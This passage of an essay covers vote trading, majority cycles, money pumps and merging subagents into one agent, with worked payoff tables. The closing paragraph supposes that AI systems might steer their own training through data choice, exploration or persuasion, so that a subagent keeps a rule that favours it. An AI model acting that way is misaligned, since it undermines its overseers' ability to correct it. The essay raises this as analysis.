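| Trades so far | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
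| Members 2 and 3 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Then members 1 and 2 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Then members 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade benefits the two members who make it, but by the end no proposal passes and everyone is worse off than at the start. The members rank the four rows exactly as they rank z, y, x and w in the four-option example, and the group went through the same sequence without an agenda setter.

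This connection between cycles and profitable trades holds more generally. The economist Peter Bernholz proved that if a majority can gain by trading votes across two yes-or-no issues, there must be a majority cycle. Miller's *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox* gives a short proof for any number of issues. The proof assumes that the number of members is odd, that nobody is indifferent, and that each member's view of one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out.

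In one possible result, the majority gets its way on every issue. Any other result goes against the majority on at least one issue, so it loses to the result that follows the majority on that issue and is otherwise the same. If a majority also prefers some trade to the result in which the majority always gets its way, then every possible result loses to another, and there must be a cycle. Conversely, if every result loses to another, so does the one in which the majority always gets its way, so a majority could gain from a trade.

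Members can trade votes even when there is no cycle and most of them dislike the outcome. *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading* (Schwartz 1977) shows that a group voting separately on each issue will choose an unbeaten result if there is one, and that vote trading can lead it to a different result.

Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 support proposal X, while 3, 4 and 5 support proposal Y. Members 1 and 4 each care most about defeating the proposal they oppose, and members 2 and 5 care most about passing the one they support. Without trades, both proposals pass, and this result is the Condorcet winner. But members 1 and 4 can agree to vote against both. Both proposals then fail by three votes to two, which leaves members 2, 3 and 5 worse off.

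In *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, Palfrey and Casella prove that there is always a finite series of trades that leads to a distribution of votes from which no coalition wants to trade again. If any coalition can form, the result is never Pareto-dominated.

Trading can still end very badly for one member. In the six-proposal example, members 2 and 3 could follow their first trade with a second one between themselves, leaving member 1 with −8 and the other two with 5 each. The total payoff would have fallen from 6 to 2, yet no further trade would benefit everyone involved in it.

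These results assume that members judge each trade as if the vote came immediately afterwards. Casella and Macé report that when members look further ahead, trading may be unable to reach a stable distribution. In a laboratory experiment, more than two thirds of the final distributions were stable, but many trades changed no one's payoff.

### Buying votes

Bernholz, in *Social Choice, Coase Theorem, Contracts, and Logrolling*, argues that people who can make binding contracts without transaction costs will reach a stable result that isn't Pareto-dominated, even when their majority preferences are cyclic. This extends the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can bargain their way out of harms they impose on one another.

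The contracts have to be binding because otherwise someone can always make a better offer. *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, another chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, discusses three road projects that share a fixed grant. Any two can split the grant equally and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of them more than half, and the new pair can be broken up in the same way. A contract that neither partner can leave would end the bargaining, but the excluded project would still get nothing. If the hungry and tired parts of an agent signed such a contract, an outsider might no longer be able to exploit the agent, but its playful part could lose everything.

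A market in votes could concentrate power even further. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) analyses people who can buy and sell votes before a yes-or-no decision. In the equilibrium they construct, any trade leaves one person with enough votes to decide alone, and people do worse on the whole than under ordinary majority voting. If the same part of an agent bought control every time, the agent would choose consistently, because it would follow that part's ranking. It could still cycle if a different part bought control for each decision.

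### Merging or sharing power

The parts could also stop voting and merge into an agent with a single utility function. The main argument for this is that any other arrangement is inefficient, meaning that some part could gain without another losing. The set of combinations of expected utilities that the parts can achieve is convex, because they can use a lottery to mix any two combinations. For every efficient point, there is therefore a straight line, or a plane if there are three parts, that touches the edge of the set at that point without crossing it. The slope gives weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum. So an efficient agreement always maximises some weighted sum of the parts' utilities, and the parts only need to bargain over the weights.

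This can lead to extreme results. Suppose one part wants to spend a $90 budget on food, another wants to spend it on bedding, and each values every dollar spent on its choice equally. The part with the greater weight gets the whole $90. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care how it divides the money, so a tiny bribe could decide the split.

Most preferences are probably less extreme. If each part's utility is the logarithm of its spending, equal weights give each part $45, and doubling the first part's weight gives it $60 and the other $30. If a part did value every dollar equally, it would value a 50% chance of $90 as much as a certain $45.

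Lack of trust is a more serious obstacle. Before a merger, each part has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. Afterwards, a part that has given up its vote has no way to enforce the agreed weights. The parts could try to solve this by building a new agent together, checking its goals and then handing over their resources. But they would have to read those goals, which is difficult if the goals are spread across a neural network. Even then, a part could change what it wants before the merger to get a better deal.

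*Coalitional agency* proposes that agents may remain coalitions because their goals act somewhat like subagents that try to preserve their own influence. A goal that gained influence early can keep it even after other parts of the agent have become much more intelligent, just as childhood goals still affect many adults. Countries can work similarly. The United States began as a coalition of states and has had to balance their rights against the advantages of central power ever since.

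Coalitions also need their agreements to last. *Coalitional agency* suggests that an agent has a reason to keep its earlier commitments because, if it breaks them, its future self may break its current ones. This is speculative, as is the assumption that goals inside an agent understand their situation well enough to bargain. Sharing power doesn't by itself prevent exploitation, because a coalition that settles disagreements by majority vote can still have a cycle.

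A merger would be easier to arrange if every part clearly gained from it. Lee and colleagues model the merged agent's probability distribution as a weighted product of its parts' distributions, and a part's utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability that part assigns to it. They show that with at least three outcomes, every part can be better off than acting alone. This is impossible with only two outcomes, or if the merged agent simply averages its parts' probabilities.

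Suppose a hungry part and a tired part both mainly want to play. With equal weights, the merged agent plays a little more often than either part would alone.

| | Eat | Sleep | Play | Each part's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry part alone | 8% | 2% | 90% | −0.375 |
| Tired part alone | 2% | 8% | 90% | −0.375 |
| Merged by multiplying | 4.1% | 4.1% | 91.8% | −0.360 |
| Merged by averaging | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.417 |

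The gain from merging depends on how much the parts agree. If the hungry part's probabilities were 45%, 5% and 50%, and the tired part's were 5%, 45% and 50%, both would lose from an equal merger. Lee and colleagues also prove that a part can gain while one of its own subagents loses. So their results show that a merger can benefit every part, but they don't show that parts with opposed preferences, like the members of a majority cycle, would agree to one.

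### Whether losses lead to change

Losing money may not give an agent with cyclic preferences a reason to change them. Such an agent pays to trade from z all the way back to z, which it would rather not have done, but it also thought each trade was worth its fee. Its preferences don't explain why it should judge the trades by the overall loss instead of accepting the loss as the price of trades it wanted.

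Inconsistent preferences can make this problem worse. An agent that sometimes values an apple at $1 and sometimes at $2 will swap one apple for $2 and then $2 for two apples, or do the reverse. In effect, it is indifferent between one apple and two. An agent that can justify almost any exchange in this way could justify becoming less consistent as easily as becoming more consistent.

A composite agent is in a better position because its members have consistent preferences. When the group reaches w, each member can judge that z was better without relying on the group's circular preferences, so they all have a reason to want a different rule.

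But the members may not notice what is happening. In the four-option example, each member is on the winning side in two of the three votes between z and w, so the rule may seem to serve them well. The setter has good reason to encourage this impression, because a setter who collects a small fee on each trip round the cycle earns more if the group neither changes its rule nor runs out of money.

Competition could favour consistent agents even if no agent ever decided to change, but only if exploiters find the inconsistent ones and take enough from them to matter. Suppose an agent's wealth would grow by 5% a year, but money pumps reduce this to 4.9%. After a century, the agent will be about 9% poorer than an otherwise identical rival that nobody exploits, but about 10% richer than a consistent rival whose wealth grows by only 4.8% because it is slightly worse at its work.

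In the common-fund example, by contrast, the setter takes $87 of the group's $90 in three votes. Agents that could lose their money this way wouldn't last long where exploiters were common. But an agent could protect itself without being fully consistent, by giving each part a veto over its own share of the fund or by refusing to deal with strangers.

### Designers and training

A designer can change the rule without the parts' consent. *Why Not Subagents?* mentions designers, evolution and *stochastic gradient descent* as possible ways for an agent's preferences to become complete even if its parts never look ahead. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters by small amounts to improve its score on examples.

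Training of this kind corrects only mistakes that affect the score. In the earlier example, three AI agents vote on how to spend a company's budget. If their training consisted of single purchases, a majority cycle would never cost them anything, so training would not push them to remove it. If each agent were rewarded only for its own goal, training might make it better at outvoting the others. Training the committee as a whole on long series of offers, with a score that fell whenever it wasted money, would push it much harder to change its rule.

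Designers also have their own interests. A company that wants its committee to spend money well has a reason to prevent cycles, but a supplier that both provides the committee's software and sells to it might prefer to leave the rule as it is.

In the long term, AI systems may be able to affect their own training by choosing the data, controlling which behaviour they try out, or persuading people to train them differently. This is the reply to one objection to *Coalitional agency*, which is that gradient descent changes a network whether or not its parts agree. A subagent with this kind of influence could protect a voting rule under which it usually wins, even if the rule costs the whole agent money.
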